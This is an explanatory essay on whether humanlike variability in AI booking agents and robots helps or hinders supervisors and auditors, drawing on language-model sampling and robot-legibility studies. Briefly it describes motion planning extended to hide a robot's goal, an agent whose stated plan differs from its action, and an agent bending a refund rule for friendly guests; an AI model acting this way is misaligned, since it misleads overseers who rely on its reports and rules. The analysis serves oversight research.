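# Humanlike variability and predictability in AI systems that people oversee

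## The question and the two opposing arguments

A machine shows humanlike variability when its behavior varies across similar situations in a range or pattern that resembles people's. A hotel receptionist, for example, words the same greeting several ways in a morning, spends longer on some requests than others, and sometimes asks for the dates before the name. AI assistants can vary in these ways too, and a robot's arm can take slightly different routes to the same cup. Engineers can suppress much of this variation, but there is disagreement about whether they should when people have to supervise the machine. The evidence comes from two research communities that seldom use the same measures: human-robot interaction, which studies how people perceive, predict and work with robots, and the much younger study of systems built on language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly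 predicting what comes next.

### Two booking agents

Suppose a hotel chain runs two AI agents that take bookings by chat, and each handles 90% of requests correctly. The first agent, Fixed, acts the same way every time. It opens with the same greeting, waits one second before every reply, and asks for dates, room type and payment in that order. The second agent, Clerk, varies its behavior as a human clerk would. Its greetings differ, it sometimes checks availability before it asks about the room, and it takes longer to answer unusual requests. A supervisor watches forty chats on a screen and can take over any of them. Twice a year, an outside auditor reads three hundred transcripts from each agent and reports on how it treats guests. The agents have the same success rate, so the question is whether the supervisor and the auditor have some other reason to prefer one of them.

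An AI agent does more than an assistant. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent as an application that uses a large pretrained model to plan, call tools (here a room database and a payment service), observe the results and act again. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent more broadly as any autonomous system that perceives its environment and acts to achieve goals, which includes robots.

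The supervisor's job is human oversight, which means following a system while it works, understanding enough to notice trouble, and correcting or stopping it. With forty chats open, the supervisor cannot read everything, so much of the job is guessing which chat is about to go wrong. The auditor's job is a behavioural audit, which means sampling what a system does and inferring how it behaves in general, including in the thousands of chats nobody read.

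Zhang and colleagues propose studying AI agents roughly as behavioural scientists study people and animals, by observing them systematically and testing hypotheses with interventions, as the hotel's auditor does on a small scale. They give two reasons why looking inside the model is not enough. Models have grown so complex that researchers struggle to trace a given behaviour to particular components. Much of what an agent does also depends on its memory, its tools and the people it deals with, so examining the model alone would not explain the agent's behaviour.

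### Why language models vary at all

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and T is a setting called temperature. A separate piece of software, the decoder, then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. This is sampling. A low temperature piles the probability onto the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy refund desk where the model has four candidates for its next move, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

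| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, more than a third of runs begin with something other than looking up the order. A different token often changes only the phrasing of a chatbot's reply, but software executes an agent's text as an instruction, so a different token there can mean a different tool call. The tool then returns a different result, and every later step builds on it. In one example, two runs produce database queries with nearly the same text, but one selects customers whose status is "active" and the other selects those whose status is "active" or "pending".

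The agent's output is still repeatable in principle. The decoder's random numbers come from an algorithm, and if an engineer fixes the algorithm's starting value (the seed), the model, the input and the arithmetic, the agent will produce the same tokens again.

The obvious way to build Fixed, then, is to turn sampling off. Setting the temperature to zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually handles that setting by taking the top-scoring token every time. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested how consistent the resulting output is. Its *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 runs of one large open model at temperature zero, all with the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with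 "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds, which shifts the last digits of the tokens' scores. The same token usually still wins, but when two tokens nearly tie, the winner can change. In an illustration in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), one run picks "eggs" and another picks "butter". A guest's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. When Thinking Machines Lab made the server add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The change also slowed processing. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a workload that normally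 took 26 seconds took 42.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one fixed prompt, both by itself and in four kinds of batch, through a small model. Only the batch of eight gave a different text, starting at the 58th token. This shows that such flips can happen, but not how often. Auditors still have reason to care, because common testing procedures assume that the same prompt will give the same output, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out.

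Building a system with fixed behavior is harder than it sounds. Some operators can no longer set the temperature. According to Google's documentation page *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model's service ignores any temperature a developer sets. OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, lists the same change for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. There is also no setting that keeps a room database from changing between requests.

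All this is hard to reconcile with *The Agent Behavior* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which treats variable response times as distinctively human and describes agents' delays as deterministic. That may be right for a program that follows hand-written rules. But a model that samples its answers writes longer ones in some runs than in others, and longer answers take more time to write.

### Four kinds of variation

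A guest would never notice some differences between two runs of Clerk, but others can leave the guest without a bed. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish differences in surface form from differences in action, but people supervising a system need a finer distinction.

- *Variation in manner* is difference in timing, wording, tone or movement that leaves the steps and the result unchanged. Clerk writes "Good morning" to one guest and "Hello there" to the next.
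- *Variation in path* is difference in which steps the system takes, or in what order, to reach a result. Clerk checks availability first on Monday and asks about the room first on Tuesday, and both guests get what they wanted.
- *Variation in outcome* is success on some attempts at a task and failure on others.
- *Variation in commitments* is difference in which rules, limits or values the system acts on. Clerk refunds one late cancellation and refuses another that is the same in every respect the refund rule mentions.

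Two agents can have the same success rate even if only one of them varies in outcome between attempts at the same request. Suppose an agent gets request i right with probability pᵢ. Its success rate is the average of these probabilities, and the variance between attempts at request i is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Fixed and Clerk can both have a success rate of 0.9. If its surroundings stay the same, Fixed has pᵢ = 1 for nine requests in ten and pᵢ = 0 for the tenth, so its variance is zero for every request, and a request that failed once will fail again. Clerk might have pᵢ = 0.9 for every request, so its variance is 0.09, and a request that failed will probably succeed on the second try.

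An agent that changes its greeting but never its refund rule is an easy case for the division, because it varies only in manner. A warm greeting may make some guests chattier and so change the course of the conversation, but that difference comes from the guest, and the agent's later steps change because its situation has changed.

Suppose an agent applies the refund rule less strictly when a guest is friendly. In a transcript this can look like a mere difference in tone. An overseer can test for it by holding fixed everything the rule mentions, such as the cancellation date and the rate the guest paid, and changing only how friendly the messages are. If the decision changes too, the agent varies in its commitments. One could also describe the same agent as consistently following a single rule, "be lenient with pleasant people", and under that description its commitments never vary. The description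 may even be accurate, but it is no use to a hotel that has published a different rule. Commitments therefore have to be measured against the rule that the operator set and the overseer relies on, even where some other rule fits the behaviour better.

Skipped steps are harder to classify. Clerk might confirm a guest's identity before altering some bookings but not others, yet make every alteration correctly. If the check is just one way of avoiding mistakes, this is variation in path. If the hotel has promised that nobody can alter a booking without the check, it is also variation in commitments. Readers can't tell which from a transcript alone, because the behaviour is the same either way. A small change in wording can also change a commitment. Dropping "usually" from "refunds usually take five days" turns the sentence into a promise.

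### Response and noise, design and inheritance

Clerk takes longer over odd requests. That is a response to circumstances, and it would recur if the same request came in again. Its choice between two greetings may track nothing whatever. Let Y be some measurable feature of behaviour, say the seconds before a reply, and let X be the request. The total variance then splits in two:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

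The first term, called the response, is how much the average delay differs from one request to another. The second, called noise or run-to-run variation, is how much the delay varies when the same request is repeated. An auditor who sees each request only once observes the sum of the two terms and cannot separate them.

What counts as noise also depends on what the observer can see. In the temperature-zero runs, the server's input includes other users' requests, and the same input always gives the same output. A single guest can't see those requests, so to the guest the output varies for no visible reason. A response can also be less welcome than noise. Laxity toward friendly guests is a response, but a hotel would probably prefer noise.

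Variation also differs in origin. A developer who gives Clerk twenty greetings and a random pause has designed the variation in and can delete it. Other variation is inherited from sampling, batching and the human writing the model was trained on. Nobody chose the pattern of this inherited variation, and it is harder to remove, as the example of the slower server shows.

### Whether the variation is humanlike

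The example assumes that Clerk varies as a person does, but a real language model may not. When researchers give models survey questions, the models' answers mostly vary less than people's. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) had models answer as particular people, each described in the prompt, and compared the answers with those the real people had given. For the median question, the standard deviation of the models' answers was 0.63 times the human figure in one dataset, and 0.58 and 0.49 times in two others. The ratio was 0.99 in a fourth dataset, on the 2016 US election, but the main analysis included only four of its questions.

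In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o each question 50 times in the same role. For 57% of the role and question pairings, all 50 answers were identical. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model returned 42 in 78% of calls. Yet it could describe a spread of answers quite accurately when asked for the percentages. They trace much of the loss of variety to the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In one family of open models, the gap between the requested and actual spread of answers grew at every stage of that training, from 0.236 to 0.442 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap.

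GPT-4o is an old model, but other studies have found the same pattern. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that the answers of models with assistant training varied less than people's, while models without that training gave erratic and often invalid answers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studied strategies in a game about racing to develop AI. The 341 human players showed multiple types of strategy, but 99.2% of the play of GPT-5-nano, a newer model, fell into just one of them.

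Some of these comparisons are less direct than they look, because they compare variation among people with variation across repeated runs of one model. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) report that ratings of one moral scenario by many people, on a scale from −4 to 4, had a standard deviation of 1.8, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings over ten queries had a standard deviation of 0.04. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) explains that repeated runs of a model give noise around one fixed judgment, whereas people's answers vary because their judgments differ.

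The fairer comparison for a booking agent is with one clerk on different days, because a machine that reproduced the spread of a whole population would be more like a desk with a new clerk for every guest. In one dataset that Ahn and colleagues used, the same participants answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart, and 38.8% of the variance in how they departed from the average answer was noise that did not carry over from one session to the next. A model's spread can be widened without reproducing the rest of the human pattern. Training a model on people's earlier answers raised its spread from 63% of the human figure to 93%, but the model then captured less of what was particular to each person. These findings come from survey answers and one game, so they don't show how a model's pauses or order of steps compare with a clerk's.

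### The two arguments

The argument against humanlike variability goes like this.

1. An agent that varies as people do can act in several ways in one and the same situation, so an observer predicts its next act less accurately than the next act of an agent that always does the same thing.
2. Overseers decide when to step in by predicting what a system will do, and auditors predict the cases they have not seen from the cases they have.
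3. So humanlike variation makes overseers and auditors worse at their work.
4. Variation like a person's also makes a machine seem human, and people trust a machine that seems human beyond what its reliability justifies.
5. People check less where they trust more.
6. So humanlike variation weakens oversight twice over: trouble is harder to foresee, and fewer people are looking for it.

At the hotel, Fixed always replies after one second, so if it takes four, the supervisor knows at once that something is wrong. Clerk takes four seconds several times an hour, and the supervisor, who has come to think of it as a conscientious colleague, has stopped noticing the delays. In *The Agent Behavior*, Zhang and colleagues raise the related worry that as agents come to act more like people, the two become harder to tell apart, which complicates regulation and oversight.

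The argument in favour starts from the observer's side.

1. People predict one another with a mental model, a working idea of what someone will do and when they will fail, which they have built up over a lifetime among other people.
2. A machine that varies as people do fits that model. A machine that never varies does not, and its observers have to learn a new one.
3. Some humanlike variation depends on the state of the machine. A hesitation, for instance, can mark a case that the machine is likely to get wrong.
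4. Observers form more accurate expectations when they can use a model they have practised and can see signs of the machine's state.
5. So humanlike variation helps overseers and auditors to do their work.

Suppose a guest who wants one room for two nights writes to ask for two rooms for one night, "or possibly the other way round". Clerk stalls, and the supervisor, who has seen new receptionists stall the same way, opens the chat and sorts out the booking. Fixed takes one second to reply, as it does with everyone, and books two rooms for one night.

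## Predictable behaviour and legible behaviour

Both arguments about humanlike variability depend on how well an observer predicts a machine, and "predict" can mean foreseeing the steps from a known goal or inferring the goal from observed steps. When Fixed misreads the ambiguous request and books two rooms for one night, it asks for dates, room type and payment as it always does. Anyone who knew it was making that booking could have predicted those steps. But Fixed would take the same steps to book one room for two nights, so a supervisor who sees only the steps can't tell which booking it is making.

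Roboticists call behaviour *predictable* to the extent that it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. They call it *legible* to the extent that an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) drew this distinction for robot arms in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* and found that the two properties can conflict. A movement that makes the goal clear early may be unexpected even to someone who knows the goal.

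### From goal to action, and from action to goal

If you know that a friend wants coffee, you expect her to pour beans into the grinder, and if you see her pouring the beans, you conclude that she wants coffee. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) take these two inferences from the psychology of how people interpret actions. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, while legible motion helps an observer infer the goal from the action.

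They also use handwriting to illustrate the difference between predictability and legibility. People write clearly on a form and scrawl in a diary, so a friend who opened the diary would be surprised to find neat writing, even though it is easier to read.

A robot arm might reach for the right-hand one of two objects that stand close together on a table. An observer who knows the goal expects the arm to reach straight for it. But for the first half of a straight reach, the movement looks much like a reach for the left-hand object. If the hand first swings out to the right, an observer who doesn't know the goal can identify it sooner, but the route is odd.

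Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, put the contrast in terms of probability. Let ξ be a movement and g a goal. Predictable motion maximises P(ξ | g), the probability of the movement given the goal, and legible motion maximises P(g | ξ), the probability of the goal given the movement. Bayes' rule links them:

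P(g | ξ) ∝ P(ξ | g) · P(g)

The most predictable movement towards a goal is also the most legible when it would be very unlikely under every other goal. A robot in a corridor that drives straight for one end is very unlikely to be heading for the other. Fixed's usual steps are equally likely under both bookings, so they don't show which one it is working on.

### The two scores

To score a movement, Dragan and Srinivasa need a number for how odd it looks. They assume that people expect a machine to be efficient, and they write C[ξ] for the cost of the movement ξ as the observer sees it. The cost might be the length of the path, for instance. The predictability score is then

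Predictability = exp(−C[ξ])

which is 1 for a movement that costs nothing and shrinks towards 0 as the cost grows.

For legibility they model an observer who has seen the robot go from its start S to its present position Q. The observer gives each possible goal G the probability

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) · P(G) · exp(−C[S→Q] − V(Q,G)) / exp(−V(S,G))

Here C[S→Q] is the cost of the path so far, V(Q,G) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, and V(S,G) is the lowest cost of getting from the start to G. P(G) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing the path, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The fraction compares the best path to G that begins with the observed path against the best path to G overall. A goal stays probable as long as the robot's path so far is close to an efficient way of reaching it.

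The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) falls with time. With f(t) = T − t, where T is the movement's duration, a moment near the start counts for much more than one near the end, when any movement makes its goal obvious.

In this example, shorter paths are better. A robot starts at (0, 0), its true goal is at (1, 4), and the other possible goal is at (−1, 4). Both goals are 4.12 from the start and equally likely before the robot moves. Halfway along the direct path, at (0.5, 2), the robot has travelled 2.06. It is 2.06 from the true goal and 2.50 from the other.

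- Right-hand goal: exp(−2.06 − 2.06 + 4.12) = 1
- Left-hand goal: exp(−2.06 − 2.50 + 4.12) ≈ 0.645

The right-hand goal therefore has probability 1 / 1.645, or about 0.61. If the robot goes through (1.5, 2) instead, the same calculation gives 0.645 for the right-hand goal and 0.206 for the left-hand one. The detour fits both goals worse, but the wrong one much worse, so the probability of the true goal rises to 0.76.

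| Route to the goal at (1, 4) | Total length | Probability of the true goal at the point named |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, through (0.5, 2) | 4.12 | 0.61 |
| Detour to the right, through (1.5, 2) | 4.56 | 0.76 |
| Detour to the left, through (−0.5, 2) | 4.56 | 0.39 |
| Far to the right, through (10, 2) | 19.42 | 0.88 |

At constant speed, with the weight T − t, the legibility score is about 0.58 for the direct path and 0.64 for the detour to the right. The detour's predictability score is only 65% of the direct path's.

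These probabilities assume an attentive observer. Goyal and colleagues divide the cost by λ, which represents the observer's inattention, much as temperature divides a language model's scores. At λ = 2, the direct path gives a probability of 0.55 and the detour to the right gives 0.64. As λ grows, every goal tends towards the same probability, and the observer learns less and less from the movement.

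In some scenes, exaggerating a movement makes it less legible. Dragan and Srinivasa find that when the true goal is the middle one of three, the straight movement is the most legible, because swinging out to either side suggests a neighbouring goal.

### When people watched the videos

The formulas describe a hypothetical observer, so Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether real observers behave similarly. The videos showed three characters reaching for one of two objects close together: a dot moving on a plane, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human with the head cropped out so that viewers could not follow the eyes. Each character had one reach that scored higher on predictability and one that scored higher on legibility.

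Participants who knew the goal drew the path they expected, watched the video and rated how well the two matched from 1 to 7. The others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They earned more the sooner they guessed correctly, and nothing if they guessed wrong.

On average, the results matched the formulas' predictions. Legible reaches earned 6.75 points and predictable ones 5.73, compared with about 2.5 for guessing at random moments. The predictable reaches matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. But both effects were small, each accounting for about 2% of the variance. Dragan and Srinivasa count both the human and the dot as successes on predictability, although the p-value they print for the human, 0.28, is well above the usual threshold and may be a misprint.

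The legible reach helped least when a human made it. Viewers guessed correctly but took longer to do so, and Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people lose confidence as soon as a human moves a little strangely. If they are right, a machine that moves very much like a person might have less room to exaggerate its movements than one that clearly doesn't.

The prediction about expectations failed for HERB, because people found the supposedly odd reach at least as expected as the direct one. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five people how they thought HERB would move, and each gave a different answer. One expected the robot to come in from the side because its hand was too big and would otherwise knock over the other object. Another thought it would be more careful than a human. A third thought it could move only one joint at a time, a fourth expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and the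 fifth expected it to push against the other object for support.

This failure matters to both arguments about variability. Whether behaviour is predictable depends on who is watching, and the five people had no shared expectation for HERB to match. A humanlike reach would have surprised several of them, because they were reasoning about what a machine with that body could do. The argument for humanlike variation assumes that people apply their model of other people to a machine, but at least some of the five didn't do this with HERB.

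### How far a machine can exaggerate

The last row of the table shows a flaw in the legibility score. The robot that goes by way of (10, 2) travels nearly five times as far as it needs to, yet it gets the highest score of the four. Anyone watching would more likely conclude that it was leaving the room. The formula divides all the probability among the goals on its list, so it always assigns zero probability to the robot having some other goal or being broken.

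Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, dealt with this by capping the cost. Their planner searches for the most legible movement among those with C[ξ] ≤ β, a range they call a trust region. To find where to set the cap, they recruited 320 people and kept 297 usable responses. Each person watched the dot move under one of seven caps, from no exaggeration up to β = 320. Legibility rose until β = 40 and then stopped rising. They had expected it to fall after that, but it didn't fall significantly.

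Most people who saw the wildest path had either guessed at once or waited until the end, so the measure didn't capture what happened in between. In a follow-up with 90 people, Dragan and Srinivasa showed only the first half of the path. Confidence, which counted against people who guessed wrong, was now higher at β = 40 than at either extreme. At β = 320, people were much more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal.

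Some departure from expected behaviour can be useful to an observer, but too much makes them doubt that they understand the machine at all. The value 40 applies only to one dot in one scene, so it would need retesting before anyone used it for another machine.

### Making tea with a robot

Working beside a robot is harder than watching one on video. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant fetched the ingredients from bins of the same colour. The sooner participants knew which cup the robot was reaching for, the sooner they could start fetching.

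Every participant did three rounds of four orders, one round for each kind of motion, and the researchers balanced the sequence of rounds across participants. The *predictable* motion went straight to the cup. The *legible* motion exaggerated towards the correct side. The *functional* motion came from a common type of planner that searches at random for any collision-free path. Its paths twist about, and the researchers deliberately chose the least legible of several candidates. All three motions took the same time. The third order of each round was the main test, when the two remaining cups stood close together.

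Legible motion cut coordination time (how long a participant took to work out the right cup) by 33% compared with predictable motion. Seventeen of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. Coordination took by far the longest with the erratic functional motion. When the cups stood far apart, predictable and legible motion did equally well, as the formula implies.

Some participants who guessed the cup early lost some of the time they had gained by looking back at the robot to make sure, so the total time to fill the order didn't differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. Twelve of the 18 participants still preferred the legible motion.

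Participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more *predictable* than the direct one. Some called it natural or efficient, though it wasn't, and some remembered the direct motion as starting towards the wrong cup. The researchers suggest that people mistook motion that was easy to work with for motion they would have expected. They tested this online with 16 people who didn't have to guess the cup, but only imagined the reach and then compared it with videos. About 70% chose the direct motion as the better match.

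The erratic motion drew comments about the robot's intentions. One participant said it "tricked me", and another thought it was "playing on purpose". Others thought the robot was searching or had its own agenda. One person liked this version best, and a couple rated it the most intelligent of the three. People saw purpose in movements that had none, and a supervisor who did the same with an agent's random choices would form false beliefs about the agent.

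But the study can't show what random variation does, because the erratic motion followed a fixed path for each cup, the same for every participant, which someone could in principle have learned. One participant noticed that the cups also came in the same order every round. By his third round, which happened to be the erratic one, he could use that order to identify the cup almost immediately.

### Why asking people is not enough

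The mix-up in the ratings also appeared outside the tea task. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) developed a questionnaire on how transparent a robot seems, with separate scales for illegibility, explainability and predictability. Their studies had 1,223 participants in all. In one experiment, 322 people looked at pictures of a robot heading for its charging station. The researchers set the robot's explainability, legibility and predictability each to low or high. Changing any one of the three shifted the ratings on all three scales.

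A person who calls a machine predictable may therefore mean that it gave good explanations or was pleasant to work with. The safer test for oversight is to stop the machine partway, ask people what it will do next, and count how often they are right.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, did this with software that helps people steer a robot. The software predicts which object the person wants and steers towards it, and the person has to judge whether the prediction is right. In a simulation with 20 people, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which of two nearby objects the software had selected. With ordinary, efficient help, people answered correctly in 54% of trials, barely better than chance. This rose to 96% when the help was moderately exaggerated and 99% when it was strongly exaggerated.

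Some participants found the strongest setting too assertive. On a real arm, 15 people steered 27% less when the help was legible, but the task took 12% longer. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the software is confident and wrong, which is the case an overseer most needs to catch. They say legible help could make such an error easier to notice, which is plausible but still a guess.

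*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result from a task closer to the supervisor's job. Sixty people watched a robot arm put coloured shapes into holes and pushed it onto the right course when they thought it was going wrong. Some saw legible motion, some predictable motion and some deliberately misleading motion. The type of motion had no significant effect on how many necessary corrections people missed or how many needless ones they made, but the robot's skill did. People missed 11% of the necessary corrections with a robot that was heading for failure in three trials out of four, compared with 3% with a robot that was heading for failure in one out of four.

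The study had only ten people in each condition, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Timing may also explain the result. With both legible and predictable motion, people intervened when, on average, only 4% to 16% of the path remained. By then, the goal of even an ambiguous movement is mostly clear. Legible motion helps people recognise the goal earlier, which may be of little use to an overseer who can wait.

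A machine can also be legible about the wrong thing. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk up and down a narrow hallway while a robot came the other way. The version that made its destination clear got the lowest competence ratings of the five they tried, below even a version with no legibility built in. Pedestrians could see where the robot was going, but they wanted to know which side it would pass on.

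The researchers tried several ways of showing the side. The two versions that adapted to the side the person seemed to be choosing got the highest competence ratings, about 5.7 on a nine-point scale. When the researchers picked the side at random beforehand, the rating was 5.05, the same as for the robot with no legibility. People did walk more smoothly with the random side than with no signal, so a clear signal helped even when the choice was arbitrary. It helped more when the choice made sense to the person coming the other way.

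### Predictable by construction

All these scores need to know what the observer expects, and HERB showed how easily engineers get that wrong. In October 2026, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, proposed to stop assuming a cost and to estimate expectations from human demonstrations. For a known goal g in a situation s, they would collect movements that people choose or endorse and fit a probability distribution p to them. A robot's movement ξ, cut into N time steps, then scores

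Predictability = (1/N) · log p(ξ | g, s)

Corrections can refine the estimate. If people tend to stop the robot during a certain kind of movement, its probability goes down.

If the demonstrations are people's own movements, humanlike motion is predictable by definition. This would give the argument for humanlike variability a formal basis that it otherwise lacks. But it assumes that people expect a robot to move as they would, and several of HERB's viewers did not. Pagliarani and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations may not suit a robot's body. They describe the score as a proxy that should be checked against how surprised people are, how well they anticipate the robot and how often they step in.

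Even when people expect a robot to move as they would, it scores higher by always making their most common movement than by copying their variability. Suppose people go by the front of the table to fetch a cup 70% of the time and by the back 30% of the time, for no particular reason. If the choice is treated as a single step, a robot that always goes by the front scores log 0.7, or −0.36. A robot that copies the human mixture scores 0.7 · log 0.7 + 0.3 · log 0.3, or −0.61 on average. An observer who always bets on the front is right every time with the first robot and 70% of the time with the second.

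If predictability is scored by the average log p of a robot's movements, a robot that always makes the most common human movement is at least as predictable as one that varies the way people do. This holds for any distribution, because an average can't exceed the highest value. Pagliarani and colleagues themselves want a robot's normal behaviour to be smooth and repeatable.

The comparison changes if people go by the back for a reason, such as somebody standing at the front. That reason is then part of the situation s. People expect the switch, and a robot that never switches will surprise them. So the demonstrations support copying how people respond to circumstances, but not their noise.

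### What carries over to software agents

Bayes' rule applies to more than the movements of a robot arm. Dragan and Srinivasa mention that other roboticists used the same mathematics to word a robot's requests so that people would understand them. A booking agent also has goals and takes steps towards them, and some steps reveal its goals more clearly than others.

Say a guest writes that they "can't make Friday", and the agent will either cancel the booking or move it. In both cases it starts by opening the guest's record 90% of the time, so the supervisor learns nothing from that step about which it will do. Suppose it opens the refund terms first in only 10% of cancellations and 2% of moves. Even a supervisor who knew the agent was cancelling would not have expected that step. But if cancelling and moving were equally likely beforehand, seeing it raises the probability of a cancellation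 to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or 83%.

An operator could make this a rule by requiring the agent to open the refund terms before it cancels. The supervisor would then get a warning before anything irreversible happens. Supervisors who knew the rule would also expect the step, so it would be predictable as well as legible. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues leave open whether people come to expect a robot's exaggerated reaches in the same way.

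A simpler method is for the agent to announce what it will do. The closest evidence comes from *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026), in which 210 people watched short videos of a four-legged robot and were asked to predict its next action.

| Signal in the video | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
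| Spoken phrase | about 82% |
| Written phrase | about 88% |

Body movement tripled people's accuracy, yet they felt slightly less sure of their answers than with no signal. Written and spoken phrases increased both accuracy and confidence. The comparison is a little unfair to body movement, because the researchers had not optimised the movements for legibility. It still suggests that when a machine can use words, an overseer will learn more from a short, plain sentence than from the machine's manner.

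An agent can contradict its words more easily than its movements. An arm that has swung out to the right is closer to the right-hand cup, and it would need time and effort to go anywhere else. An agent that writes "I'll move your booking to Saturday" can do something else with no extra effort. The announcement and the call to the booking system are separate outputs, and a model that samples its words can produce one without the other. An announced plan makes an agent legible only as far as its later steps follow the plan, so a person or a simple program has to compare the two.

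Other parts of the theory transfer badly from robots to software agents. Almost everyone can see that a straight line is shorter than a detour, but few supervisors know which order of database queries is efficient, so they have no settled expectation for the agent to match. The possible goals are also harder to list. A robot at a table has two cups to choose from, but an agent may have misunderstood the request in a way the supervisor never considered, and evidence can't raise the probability the supervisor gives to a goal they haven't thought of. A payment also goes through in one step, so the supervisor doesn't get the several seconds of evidence that a robot's reach provides before contact.

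The hotel's auditor has less use for legibility than the supervisor does, because the auditor reads the transcript after the booking is complete. The result is already on the page, so early clues to the goal have lost most of their value. Predictability is more useful to the auditor, who can still check whether the steps were the ones to expect given that goal.

### Systematic and random departures

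Departing from what people expect can help an observer, but only when the departure depends on the goal in a regular way. In the worked example, the detour to the right is informative because the robot takes it when its goal is on the right. Suppose the robot instead tossed a coin to decide whether to swerve left or right of its direct path by the same amount. Halfway along, the true goal would have probability 0.76 after one swerve and 0.39 after the other, an average of 0.57, compared with 0.61 on the direct path. The robot would travel 4.56 either way instead of 4.12, and its goal would be harder to infer on average than if it had gone straight.

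That calculation may not be a fair test of random variation, because the observer knows nothing about the robot's habits. Suppose instead that the observer has watched it for weeks. At the halfway point, the robot averages a distance d to the right of the centre line when its goal is on the right, and d to the left when its goal is on the left. Its position varies randomly around each average, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If both goals are equally common, the observer's best guess is correct with probability Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With d = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the observer is right 84% of the time. Doubling σ to 1 lowers this to 69%. If an engineer then adds a systematic swerve that raises d to 1.5 while σ stays at 1, accuracy rises to 93%.

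A systematic departure from predictable movement can mislead an observer instead of helping. The software in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) has a single setting that runs from −1 for the most ambiguous movement, through 0 for the predictable one, to 1 for the most legible. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, extends the mathematics of legible motion to deception, so an engineer can use the same tools to show a robot's goal or to hide it.

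Humanlike variation usually contains both kinds. Clerk's longer delays over odd requests could have the same effect as a larger d. Pauses that vary for no reason add to σ, so the supervisor needs more chats to learn what a pause means. Clerk's random greetings are harmless as long as the supervisor isn't checking them for signs of trouble.

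## Whether variation makes a machine seem human, and whether that raises trust

Clerk's random greetings contain no information about a booking, but they could still weaken oversight by making Clerk seem human. The argument against humanlike variability includes the claims that such variation makes a machine seem human and that people trust a machine too much when it seems human. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a supervisor might come to see Clerk as a colleague and still check its work as carefully as a new trainee's.

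"Seeming human" can also mean two things. Some observers mistakenly believe that a person is at the controls. Others know they are dealing with a machine but still attribute intentions, feelings or other human traits to it, which is anthropomorphism. The hotel's supervisor knows that Clerk is software but can still anthropomorphise it.

### A robot with human reaction times

The experiment that deals most directly with variation tested whether people mistake a machine's behaviour for a human's. In *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine* (Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska, 2022), people sat beside iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, and did a joint Simon task with it. Coloured shapes appeared on a screen, and each partner pressed a button for one colour only. Either a program or another participant in a different room operated the robot's button,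 and the person beside the robot then had to say which.

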